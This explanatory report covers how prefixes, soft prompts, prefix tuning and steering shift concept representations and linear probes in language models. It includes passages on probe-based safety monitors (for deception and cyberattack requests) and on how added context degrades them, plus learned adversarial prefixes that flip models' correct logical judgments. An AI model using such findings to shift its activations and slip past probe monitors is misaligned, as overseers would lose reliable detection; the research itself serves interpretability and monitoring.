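# How far prefixes and in-context interventions shift concept representations in language models

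## What is a concept representation, and what can shift it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes long lists of numbers called activations for every word or part of a word it processes. Some patterns in these lists vary with ideas that a person would recognise, such as whether a statement is true, whether a film review is favourable, or which day of the week a sentence mentions. Such a pattern is a concept representation. AI safety researchers want to read these patterns because reliable ones could let them detect deception or harmful intent that is not visible in the model's output.

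A model's activations for a sentence depend on both the sentence and the text before it. The same statement can therefore produce different activations on its own, after a short instruction and at the end of a long conversation. Some of the difference may relate to the concept, and some may reflect only the extra text. How far a measurement set up in one context can be trusted in another depends on the proportion of each.

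### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every earlier layer. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

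Two components produce the updates. A feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens: it gives each token a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on, mixes their information in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the token's own stream. In models that generate text one token after another, attention is causal, meaning that a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens but never on later ones. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, wrote this as

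h_i = LM(z_i, h_<i)

where z_i is the i-th token, h_i stands for its activations at all layers, and h_<i for the activations of everything to its left. Take the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." A remark after the full stop leaves every activation of the statement exactly as it was. The same remark in front of "The" can alter all of them from the first attention step onwards, although the words of the statement and the weights of the model (the numbers it acquired in training) are the same as before.

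A model processing a statement produces activations for each token at each layer, and a researcher has to choose which to read. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" after a question, when the model was already processing the answer. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, used the last token of the prompt, just before generation starts. The layer matters too. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), early layers appear to capture surface features of a sentence, and a truth classifier that relies on them generalises poorly.

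### Concepts as directions

An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. In the simplest account, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and activations lie further along it when the concept is present. The idea comes from word vectors. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and others found that the vector for "king" minus that for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The idea is now called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the name to a 2022 paper in which Elhage and others held that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. The phrase appeared in two new papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

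The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses. It fails because several language models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can describe. The weak form covers only some features and is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a location inside it, a feature and a dataset. In one of their cases, the definition of the feature made a large difference. Researchers tried to read the board from a small network that had learned Othello from lists of moves. Linear classifiers for black against white discs reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my" against "your" discs reached 99%. The dataset determines which contexts a claim covers, so a truth direction found on isolated sentences has been shown only for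 isolated sentences.

### From a direction to a score

A probe is a small classifier that turns an activation into a score. A linear probe, an idea from Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016, has the form

s = θ · h + b

A linear probe computes the score s = θ · h + b, where h is the activation, θ is the concept direction and b is an offset. The dot product θ · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the products. Many probes then pass s through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

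There are two common ways to find θ from labelled examples. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) subtracted the mean activation of false statements from the mean activation of true ones. Logistic regression instead fits θ and b to maximize the probability of the correct labels. Lampinen and colleagues used logistic regression to fit their factuality direction on the answers to questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

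Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each. Two true statements give (3, 1) and (3, 3), and two false ones give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the difference-of-means direction is (2, 1). The first true statement's dot product with this direction is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The midpoint between the two means, (2, 1.5), has a dot product of 5.5, so setting the bias b to −5.5 puts the dividing line there. The first true statement then scores 7 − 5.5 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts to about 0.82.

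Logistic regression finds a different direction from the same four points. When a straight line can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression converges on the direction that leaves the widest gap between them, which here is (1, 0), about 27 degrees away from (2, 1). In the example, truth adds (2, 1) to an activation and a second feature, say the topic, adds (0, 2). Because these two directions are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts away from truth to avoid interference from topic. Marks and Tegmark considered this a weakness. In their experiments, the difference of means classified about as accurately as logistic regression and had more influence on the model's output.

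Now put a prefix in front of all four statements, and suppose that it adds (0, 2) to each activation. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, define the displacement in just this way: the activation under the new context minus the activation under the original one, at the same token and layer. The difference-of-means probe now gives these scores:

| Statement | Activation alone | Score | Activation after the prefix | Score |
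|---|---|---|---|---|
| True A | (3, 1) | +1.5 | (3, 3) | +3.5 |
| True B | (3, 3) | +3.5 | (3, 5) | +5.5 |
| False A | (1, 0) | −3.5 | (1, 2) | −1.5 |
| False B | (1, 2) | −1.5 | (1, 4) | +0.5 |

False B's score has crossed zero, so the probe now labels it true. With a linear probe, the change in score is the dot product of θ and the displacement. The logistic-regression score would not change, because this displacement has no component along (1, 0). A larger displacement of (−1, 2) would leave every difference-of-means score unchanged. The distance an activation moves is therefore a poor guide to how much its concept score changes, and the same displacement can change the score under one probe but not under another.

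A monitor is a probe in regular use that raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples (harmless ones, for a safety monitor) that score above the threshold. AUROC, the usual summary of a probe's quality, is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the table, both true statements outscore both false ones with and without the prefix, so AUROC is 1 in both cases. But at a threshold of zero, the prefix raises the false positive rate from 0 to 0.5.

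Even without a change of context, a real monitor can rank cases well but miss many of them once a threshold is set for raising alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.96 on one dataset. With a threshold meant to keep false positives within 5%, it caught only 64% of the cases it should have flagged.

### Readable and used

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model never uses when it writes its answer. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a linear probe can read a concept from the activations and whether later computation uses that concept. Showing that the concept is used requires changing the activations and observing the output.

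Patching is one such test. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then ran it again with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. They inserted activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model's preference from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps mattered at the city name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the end of the prompt. The end of the statement was the natural place to look for a representation of truth, because the model had processed the whole statement by then but had not yet begun the verdict.

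*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) points out that patching a whole activation shows where important information is, but not which of the activation's many features matters. Editing an input word reveals even less about location, because it shows that the output is sensitive to the word but not which route the effect takes through the network.

### Ways to shift a representation

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of adapting a model by what they change. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations while the model runs. Fine-tuning is outside the scope of this report. Prompting and steering leave the weights unchanged, so the original behaviour returns once the added text or vector is removed.

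Four of the interventions are ordinary text. A text prefix is any wording placed before the passage under study, and a system prompt is the prefix that a developer puts before the user's messages. A conversation history consists of earlier turns between user and model. These turns need not be genuine, and Lampinen and colleagues mostly replayed scripts that their model had not written. In-context examples are worked cases that set a pattern. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues used up to 128 of them in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). Each paired a question about a statement with an answer that fitted a chosen personality, such as a narcissist's. An instruction can tell the model what to think about, for example while it copies an unrelated sentence.

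A soft prefix uses learned vectors in place of words. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) placed a few trainable vectors before the embedded prompt and optimised them while keeping the model fixed. These vectors need not match the embedding of any real word, so they have no readable meaning, and Chen had to characterise them by their effects. Chen trained the prefixes to overturn correct judgments about syllogisms, for instance from "valid" to "invalid". No added premise can make a valid argument invalid, so a prefix that caused this change could not have been working as a legitimate extra premise. In Gemma 4 31B, learned prefixes overturned 54 to 56% of correct "valid" judgments under new wordings and rephrased prompts, while random vectors of matched size overturned fewer than 1%.

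Li and Liang's prefix tuning supplies learned activations for the prefix positions at every layer. It sets activations directly only at these added positions. The model still computes the activations of the text itself, and the prefix influences them.

Steering edits the text's own activations. In the standard recipe, which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out, a researcher takes the difference of means between prompts with and without the wanted behaviour, and adds a multiple of it at a chosen layer:

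x ← x + αv

The number α sets the strength. In the two-dimensional example, adding (2, 1) to False A turns (1, 0) into (3, 1), exactly the activation of True A. In a real network, adding a vector is not guaranteed to produce an exact match. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows.

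| Intervention | What the experimenter adds | Direct edit of activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Text prefix or system prompt | Words | No |
| Conversation history | Earlier turns, real or scripted | No |
| In-context examples | Worked cases | No |
| Instruction about what to think | A request in words | No |
| Soft prefix at the input | Learned vectors in place of words | No |
| Prefix tuning | Learned activations at every layer | Only at the added positions |
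| Steering | A vector added to the residual stream | Yes, in the text itself |

### Why a change of context matters for probes

Developers often have little choice but to fit a probe on one collection of contexts and use it on others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, and the team's best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a second language model for the same job. Existing probe designs trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Training on long inputs raised the cost of training more than tenfold, so the team redesigned the probes instead. The work informed the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model.

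A probe's reading carries over from one context to another only if the model encodes the concept the same way in both. If the new context shifts all activations together, as in the table, the ranking stays the same and a new threshold corrects the error. If the direction that separates true from false has changed, no threshold will help and the probe has to be refit. The encoding can even reverse, which pushes AUROC below 0.5. Lampinen and colleagues found that after some conversations, false answers on the topic under discussion scored as more factual than true ones. A reversed score may mean that the probe has stopped measuring truth or that the model now represents the false answer as true, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

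## How do prefix tokens reach the representation of later text?

A prefix can affect later text only through attention, because no other operation moves information between tokens. Each layer combines the outputs of several attention heads, which run in parallel and have their own weight matrices. The effect of a prefix has a simple, exact form for a single head but not for a whole network, because each layer works on activations that earlier layers have already changed.

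### The effect on one attention head

A head computes three vectors from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to and including i, and gives token j the weight

w_j = exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a key. The head's output for token i is the average of the value vectors v_j, weighted by w_j. Dividing by the total weight makes the shares add up to 1. The name for this exponentiating and dividing is the softmax.

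Call the text under study the content, and let C be the total weight of the content tokens. Without a prefix the output is

o = (Σ_content w_j v_j) / C

A prefix with total weight P adds terms to both the sum and the divisor:

o′ = (Σ_prefix w_j v_j + Σ_content w_j v_j) / (P + C)

By the definition of o, the content sum equals C·o. In the same way the prefix sum equals P·p, where p is the weighted average of the prefix's value vectors. Write a for the prefix's share of the attention, P / (P + C). Then

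o′ = (1 − a)·o + a·p

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) derived this form for learned prefixes, and *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism* (2024) wrote the weight a explicitly as the prefix's share of the softmax. The algebra also applies to ordinary words, because it doesn't depend on where the keys and values came from. Subtracting o from both sides gives the displacement of the head's output, a·(p − o). A prefix therefore has a large effect on a head when it receives much of the attention and its values differ from what the head would have output without it.

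Suppose the content consists of three tokens with weights 6, 2 and 1, so that C is 9, and the prefix has weight 1. Then a, the prefix's share of the attention, is 1/10. Adding the prefix reduces the content tokens' shares from 67%, 22% and 11% to 60%, 20% and 10%, but their ratio is still 6 to 2 to 1. If more text follows and C grows to 99, a falls to 1/100.

A token late in a long document can still attend strongly to an instruction at the top if its query matches the instruction's keys well. The weights are exponential in the query-key score, so a prefix key that scores 2.4 higher has about 11 times the weight, which brings a back to 0.1 even against a content weight of 99.

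The derivation assumes that the content tokens keep the same weights when a prefix pushes them to later positions. This holds in the first layer of models with rotary position embeddings, such as the Llama family, because the comparison of two tokens depends on the distance between them. In a model that adds an absolute position code to each token, moving the text changes the inputs.

### From one layer to the next

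Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, concluded from the decomposition that a prefix cannot change the relative attention among content tokens. If "tomato" attends more to "salad" than to any other content token, it will do so with any prefix, because a prefix can only scale all the content weights down together. If the prefix is a single learned vector, p is the same for every input, so the prefix pushes the head's output towards one fixed point, and the content affects only how strongly it pushes, through a. With n vectors, p can vary within a space of at most n dimensions. In practice the learned prefixes did not use this freedom, because attention was divided among their positions in nearly the same proportions whatever the input.

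One test used a transformer with one layer and one head, which had been trained to sort ten digits into ascending order and did so with 91% accuracy. Retraining all the weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while a learned prefix gave 0%. Sorting in descending order requires the head to attend to the largest digits first, but it had learned to attend to the smallest.

The argument applies to one attention layer whose content inputs are the same with and without the prefix. In a text model, only the first layer meets this condition. The second layer computes its queries and keys from activations that the prefix has already changed, and Petrov and colleagues also showed that this can change its attention pattern.

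A prefix can leave the relative attention among later tokens unchanged in the first layer and still reverse it in the second. Consider a model with only attention, whose second layer scores two tokens by the dot product of their first-layer outputs. The token being updated has output (1, 0), content token A has (2, 0) and content token B has (0, 2). The scores are 2 for A and 0 for B, so A gets 88% of the attention. If a prefix with value (0, 2) takes half of every token's attention in the first layer, the three outputs become (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The scores are then 1.5 for A and 2 for B, so B gets 62% of the attention that goes to the two of them.

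Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, looked for such changes in full-sized models. They trained prefixes for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B to label the emotion in online comments, then extracted the final layer's attention weights. They removed the weights on the prefix and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, which cancels the uniform shrinking by 1 − a. The resulting pattern still differed substantially from the original model's. They showed attention maps for two example texts, one from the training task and one from another task, so the evidence establishes that the pattern can change but not how much it usually does.

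Wang and colleagues also reported that the change in attention grows with the length of the prefix, but they measured the similarity of activations, which they treat as a close stand-in. Their score, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5 3B, the similarity to the original model was 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. This is a loose measure of the change in attention, because the term a·p moves activations even where the relative attention among content tokens stays fixed. The results do show that a longer learned prefix shifts the representation of later text further, though the second doubling in length added less than the first.

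The two papers are compatible because their claims cover different cases. That a prefix can only bias the output is an exact result for a single layer, while the change in attention patterns was observed in the last layer of a deep network. A concept probe usually reads a middle or late layer, so the single-layer result does not limit the shifts there. By that depth, a prefix can also affect a token that does not attend to it directly, because an early content token picks up information from the prefix and later tokens pick it up from that token.

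### Words, input embeddings, or keys and values

Because attention is causal, prefix tokens cannot attend to the text that follows, so their keys and values at every layer are the same whatever that text is. For the later text, any prefix therefore amounts to a fixed list of keys and values at each layer. Methods of inserting a prefix differ in which lists they can produce.

A prefix made of words gives the least freedom, because each input vector must come from the model's vocabulary. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) uses the name prompt tuning for a soft prefix at the input. These input vectors can take any value, but the model still computes the keys and values in the layers above. Prefix tuning sets those keys and values directly too, so the prefix positions need no activations or queries of their own, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) explains.

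Learned embeddings can reproduce the effect of any text prefix, and learned keys and values can reproduce the effect of any learned embeddings, but the reverse is not always true. Petrov and colleagues illustrated the difference between text and embeddings with LLaMA 7B. The model produced 24,426 different continuations when they tried each of the 32,000 vocabulary items as a one-token prompt. They found 46,812 different ten-token continuations by adjusting a single learned vector instead, and that search was not exhaustive.

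Li and Liang found the second gap when they adapted GPT-2 to turn tables of restaurant data into sentences. They scored the output by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences. Learned activations at every layer scored 69.7. Learned input embeddings scored 62.2 with ten vectors and 48.1 with one.

In the same experiment, they moved the learned activations from in front of the table to between the table and the sentence, where the activations could affect how the model wrote the sentence but not how it encoded the table. The score was still 67.9, so for this task most of the benefit did not depend on changing the representation of the input. A prefix that changes a model's answer has not necessarily changed how the model represents the text in between. Finding out whether it has requires examining the model's activations.

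### The limits of soft prefixes

Petrov and colleagues found that prefixes work well when the model already has the required skill. They trained a small transformer on four tasks (sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each and adding two to each) without indicating which one was wanted, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Putting one learned vector in front of the input raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a prefix could combine two known skills, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. Prefix accuracy was only 1% on a task that required a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs.

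*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains such limits with probability theory. A network trained to predict sequences from many sources does best if it behaves like a Bayesian reasoner, starting with a probability distribution over possible sources and narrowing it as tokens arrive. A prefix acts as extra evidence. If the target is a single source of a kind that occurred in training, enough evidence can in principle make the network predict it perfectly.

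According to the theory, this may fail in two general cases. The target may mix several sources, in which case evidence tends to concentrate belief on one of them, or the source may require behaviour unlike anything in training. The paper adds that it is hard to say what counts as unlike training for a large language model, since nobody has an explicit description of everything the model learned to predict.

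They tested the theory on networks trained on flips of coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. For that training set, the ideal prediction after n flips with k heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prefix of six flips with one head gives a prediction of 2/8, or 0.25, and if the next flip is heads, the prediction rises to 3/9, or 0.33. No sequence of six real flips can hold the ideal prediction at 0.2 as more flips follow.

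A soft prefix of six vectors achieved essentially optimal predictions and outperformed the best sequence of six real flips. It worked by putting the network into internal states that no real input produces. Soft prefixes could also turn untrained transformers into fairly good predictors of the coin. But when the target was an even mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin, no prefix made the trained network's predictions optimal, though changing its weights could.

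These are small networks on a toy problem, and it is unclear how far the limits apply to large language models. The result is mainly a reason for caution in using soft prefixes as evidence about concept representations. Soft prefixes show how far optimisation can move an activation, including to places where no sentence would put it, so the shifts they cause are not estimates of what ordinary text would do.

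### Learned prefixes against random ones

Any prefix adds weight to the softmax and moves the text to later positions, so the activations always move somewhat. Chen's syllogism experiments separate this movement from the effect of the prefix's content by using random prefixes with the same length and norm (overall size) as the learned ones. The table gives the final-layer results for learned prefixes that had passed an effectiveness test on separate examples. The distance is how far the activation at the answer position moved, and the score change is how much the wrong answer's score rose relative to the right one's.

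| Model | Distance, learned | Distance, random | Score change, learned | Score change, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.378 | 0.081 | +13.58 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.395 | 0.037 | +19.43 | +0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.046 | 0.009 | +18.28 | +0.21 |

Distances are comparable only within a model. In Qwen3.6 and Gemma, the random prefixes moved the activation about a fifth as far as the learned ones but moved the answer score only about 1% as much, so most of the change they made to the activation did not affect the answer.

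On one train-test split, even random prefixes overturned 24% of Qwen3.6's correct "valid" judgments, compared with 94% for the learned prefixes. Chen also drew 1,000 random prefixes for each of two kinds of judgment in Qwen3.6 and kept the 20 that did best on separate examples. On new problems, these overturned an average of 14% of "valid" judgments and 2% of "unsatisfiable" ones (judgments that a set of statements cannot all be true). A single random prefix is therefore a weak control, and a distribution of them is better.

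The learned prefixes seem to have worked mostly by making one answer more likely in general. When Chen left out the prefix and added 2 to the score of the wrong answer, 75% to 78% of Qwen3.6's targeted judgments flipped. Prefixes trained on one of the two tasks had little effect on the other, flipping at most 12% of Qwen3.6's answers in the intended direction. A prefix that had changed how the model represents logical relations would probably have had more effect on the other task.

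Patching supports this reading and shows how the effect travels. Chen copied activations from a run without the prefix into a run with the prefix, at one late layer. Copying them at the syllogism's tokens removed none of the prefix's effect in any of the three models. Copying them at the answer position alone removed 5% in Qwen3.6 and 1% in Gemma, but 43% in Qwen3 8B. Copying them at every token of the prompt removed 74% to 82%.

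The patching left the prefix positions unchanged, so the last few layers could still attend to the prefix directly. When all the prompt tokens were restored, only 18% to 26% of the effect remained through that direct path. When only the answer position was restored, Qwen3.6 and Gemma recovered almost all of the effect from the other tokens. By that depth, most of the influence was evidently coming through the prompt tokens rather than directly from the prefix. Tokens outside the syllogism, such as the instructions and the answer format, must have carried most of it, but Chen did not patch those regions separately. The patching also used selected cases in which the answer had flipped, so the percentages may not hold for prefixes in general.

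### Why the first token is special

In many attention heads, much of the attention goes to the first token of the input, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The same token usually carries massive activations, which are values in a few entries of its residual stream that are several orders of magnitude larger than normal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values through the network. One or two early blocks write them, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and blocks near the end cancel them by writing the opposite values. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks (an attention and a feed-forward block in each of 36 layers), the values appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72.

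According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they appear once a single entry in the input to one feed-forward network exceeds a certain size.

Massive activations matter because each block first rescales its input to a standard length. For example, two tokens with activations (1000, 3, −2) and (1000, −1, 4) become roughly (1, 0.003, −0.002) and (1, −0.001, 0.004) when scaled to length 1, which nearly erases the difference between them. A token with massive activations therefore has nearly the same keys and values in every text. Sun and colleagues liken such a token to a set of extra model parameters. They also found that changing how a model rescales its activations can suppress the massive activations while the sinks remain, so a sink does not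 depend on them.

When the input is "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the first token, "The", is likely to become the attention sink and take on the massive activations. If a sentence is added in front, the first token of that sentence probably becomes the sink instead, and "The" becomes an ordinary word. The prefix would then cause a very large displacement at "The" in the middle layers that has nothing to do with truth. This displacement would also skew an average over all the tokens of the statement.

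The other tokens should lose less influence than the attention shares suggest. In a head with a strong sink, the new prefix might take 90% of the attention (a = 0.9), but most of this goes to a token whose value vector is nearly the same as the old sink's, so the head's output may hardly change. A large share of attention on a prefix is therefore poor evidence that its content had an influence.

Keeping the first token the same in both runs avoids most of the disturbance. Many models begin every input with a start marker, which stays first if the prefix is inserted after it. If there is no marker, the run without the prefix can open with neutral filler of the same length, and the researcher can exclude the first token from any reading. Chen's soft prefixes came before the whole prompt, so both the learned and the random ones changed which position came first. The random prefixes barely moved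 the average answer score, so changing the first position alone probably has little effect on these models' answers, even though the activation at the answer position moved.

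## How is a shift measured, and how much would any added text cause?

In Chen's experiments, random prefixes moved the activation at the answer position but hardly changed the answer scores. Whether a context counts as having shifted a concept therefore depends on the measure and on the effect of meaningless text of the same length. Researchers mostly measure a shift in one of four ways: they compute the length or angle of the displacement, project it onto a concept direction, check whether an existing probe still works, or copy the displacement into another run and see how the output changes.

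### Length and cosine

Write h for an activation without the added context, h′ for the activation with it, and δ = h′ − h for the displacement. Its length is

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

Suppose activations have three dimensions and the model encodes a concept along the third. A displacement of (3, 4, 0.5) has length √25.25, or about 5.0, but moves the activation only 0.5 along the concept's dimension. That dimension accounts for 0.25 of the 25.25 squared length, or about 1%. A displacement of (0, 0, 2) is less than half as long but moves the activation four times as far along the concept's dimension.

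Shifts of the same length can also have very different effects on the rest of the network. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer towards various directions, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far the activations near the output moved. Small rotations had little effect in any direction. Rotating towards a direction that separates sentences about men from sentences about women had more effect than rotating by the same angle towards a random direction. The output distribution was up to about 70 times more sensitive to the most responsive directions than to the least responsive ones. Similarly, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, across 50 behaviours, the size of the activation difference between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked.

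The other common measure of movement is the cosine between the two activations,

cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is hard to interpret because all activations at a given layer share a large common component. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives the proportions for two models. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2, the average activation of a token type lies at a distance from the overall average of 0.6 to 0.7 times that average's own length. In the last layer of GPT-2 the ratio is 0.3.

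If two activations each deviate from their common component by r times its length, and the deviations are perpendicular to that component and to each other, the cosine between the activations is 1/(1 + r²). This is 0.70 for r = 0.65 and 0.92 for r = 0.3. Two unrelated tokens can therefore have a cosine above 0.9, so a value that high after a change of context does not show that the context left the activation unchanged.

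Averaging over all the tokens of a text makes this worse. The deviations partly cancel, so the average of n tokens deviates by about r/√n, and the cosine between two such averages rises to 1/(1 + r²/n). With r = 1, the cosine is 0.50 for single tokens, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) derives this growth with length and argues that it is large enough to dominate published comparisons between languages. If a researcher averaged over the prefix and text together, a longer prefix would make different texts look more alike, regardless of the prefix's content.

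The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting a mean activation before taking the cosine. Subtracting each context's own mean removes any displacement common to all inputs, including a real concept shift that affected them all equally. This shared displacement is kept if the original context's mean is subtracted from both sets of activations instead.

### Measures tied to a concept

The projection of the displacement on a concept direction θ is

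θ · δ / ‖θ‖

In the three-dimensional example, projecting the shift onto θ = (0, 0, 1) gives 0.5, which is only the movement along the concept axis. For a pair of statements, the change in the margin between their projections also excludes any shift common to both.

The accuracy of a projection depends on how accurately θ is estimated. If the estimated direction is (0.3, 0, 1), about 17 degrees off, the projection of (3, 4, 0.5) is 1.4/1.04, or 1.34. This is more than twice the true value because the projection now includes part of the large movement unrelated to the concept. An accurate estimate of the direction is therefore necessary when displacements are long. Even an accurate estimate can give a misleading projection if the new context has rotated the direction along which the model encodes the concept.

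A third measure is the accuracy of a frozen probe, which a researcher trains on activations from the original context and applies unchanged to activations from the new one. A drop in accuracy shows that the probe no longer fits the activations, and retraining it in the new context shows whether they still contain the information. Neither result shows that the model uses that information.

Causal transfer tests use. The experimenter runs the model under a source context S, adds the displacement that would turn its activation into the one under a target context T, and lets the remaining layers run. Aleksandrov and colleagues scored the result by how much of the gap between the two output distributions it closed:

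R = 1 − Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_patched) / Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

Here p_S, p_T and p_patched are the next-token probabilities in the source, target and patched runs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are equal. If the divergence from the target falls from 0.50 to 0.05, R is 0.9. A high R means that the copied state was enough to change the output.

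### What an average can hide

Averaging the displacement over inputs can cancel out opposite shifts. If a context moves one input by +1 along the concept axis and another by −1, the average is 0 although both moved. Many studies use the average because it seems to isolate the context's general effect.

Suppose the full displacements for two inputs are (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −1), where the third coordinate represents the concept. Their mean is (3, 4, 0), with a squared length of 25, while each displacement has a squared length of 26. The mean accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the squared length but has no component along the concept. A context that asks a question could easily have this effect, moving all inputs in the same way towards giving an answer while pushing some towards "yes" and others towards "no".

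### What padding does to activations

Aleksandrov and colleagues ran their main experiments on non-sparse models with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. The model had to decide which of five labels, such as threat or insult, applied to an online comment. They started from a plain instruction and improved on it with GEPA, prompt tuning and prefix tuning, all of which left the model's weights fixed. GEPA, an automatic search in which a language model rewrites the instruction, produced a text of about 1,850 tokens. As a control, they added a padding prompt of matched length that had not been optimised for the task.

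The F1 score for the labels runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels. On 3,000 new comments, the plain instruction scored 0.61, GEPA 0.66, prompt tuning 0.80 and prefix tuning 0.81. Under a stricter rule that also required the labels in a prescribed order, GEPA raised the plain instruction's score from 0.28 to 0.62. About 85% of that gain disappeared when order did not count, so an instruction can raise a score considerably without making the model much better at recognising insults or threats.

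The model's activations also contained much of the information before any adaptation. With the plain instruction, a linear probe at layer 18 reached an F1 of 0.79 on validation data, well above the F1 of the model's own answers.

The table compares activations at the last prompt token with those under the plain instruction. The cosines are from layer 18, and the centred ones are computed after subtracting each context's own mean. The last two columns give the share of the squared displacement that the average displacement accounts for.

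| Added context | Cosine, raw | Cosine, centred | Share of the mean, layer 6 | Share of the mean, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.961 | 0.845 | 0.948 | 0.484 |
| GEPA | 0.902 | 0.702 | 0.961 | 0.636 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.830 | 0.473 | 0.967 | 0.569 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.497 | 0.155 | 0.981 | 0.676 |

Measured as 1 minus the centred cosine, padding changed activations about half as much as GEPA did (0.155 against 0.298) and a little under a fifth as much as prefix tuning did. Padding also lowered the task score. GEPA raised the score while moving activations less than either learned method did, so distance from the original activations predicted usefulness poorly.

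The structure of the movement was also similar for padding and the three adaptations. At layer 6, one common displacement accounted for about 95% of the squared movement under every context, including padding. At layer 18, the movement left after subtracting the average was spread over roughly 500 dimensions for padding and between 476 and 573 for the three adaptations.

Frozen probes failed the same test. Probes trained under the plain instruction scored between 0.77 and 0.83 under that instruction, but between 0.16 and 0.73 under the adapted contexts. Retraining brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.80, so the label information was still present in a form that the old probes could not decode. Padding degraded the old probes in a similar way, so a probe that stops working after a change of context may be failing only because text was added.

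The size of the placebo effect depends on the model. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 padding tokens in front of ordinary prompts for ten models. Software uses these tokens to make inputs equally long and normally hides them from attention, but the team left them visible. The cosine with the original activations, averaged over layers, dropped sharply in Llama 2 7B and 13B and in two small Qwen models, but stayed high in the Gemma models. Some models may look stable partly because the study used raw cosines. In the table above, the raw cosine for padding is 0.961, while a different measure gives 0.845. Padding also changed the difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts, which many researchers use as a refusal direction, in much the same pattern as the activations.

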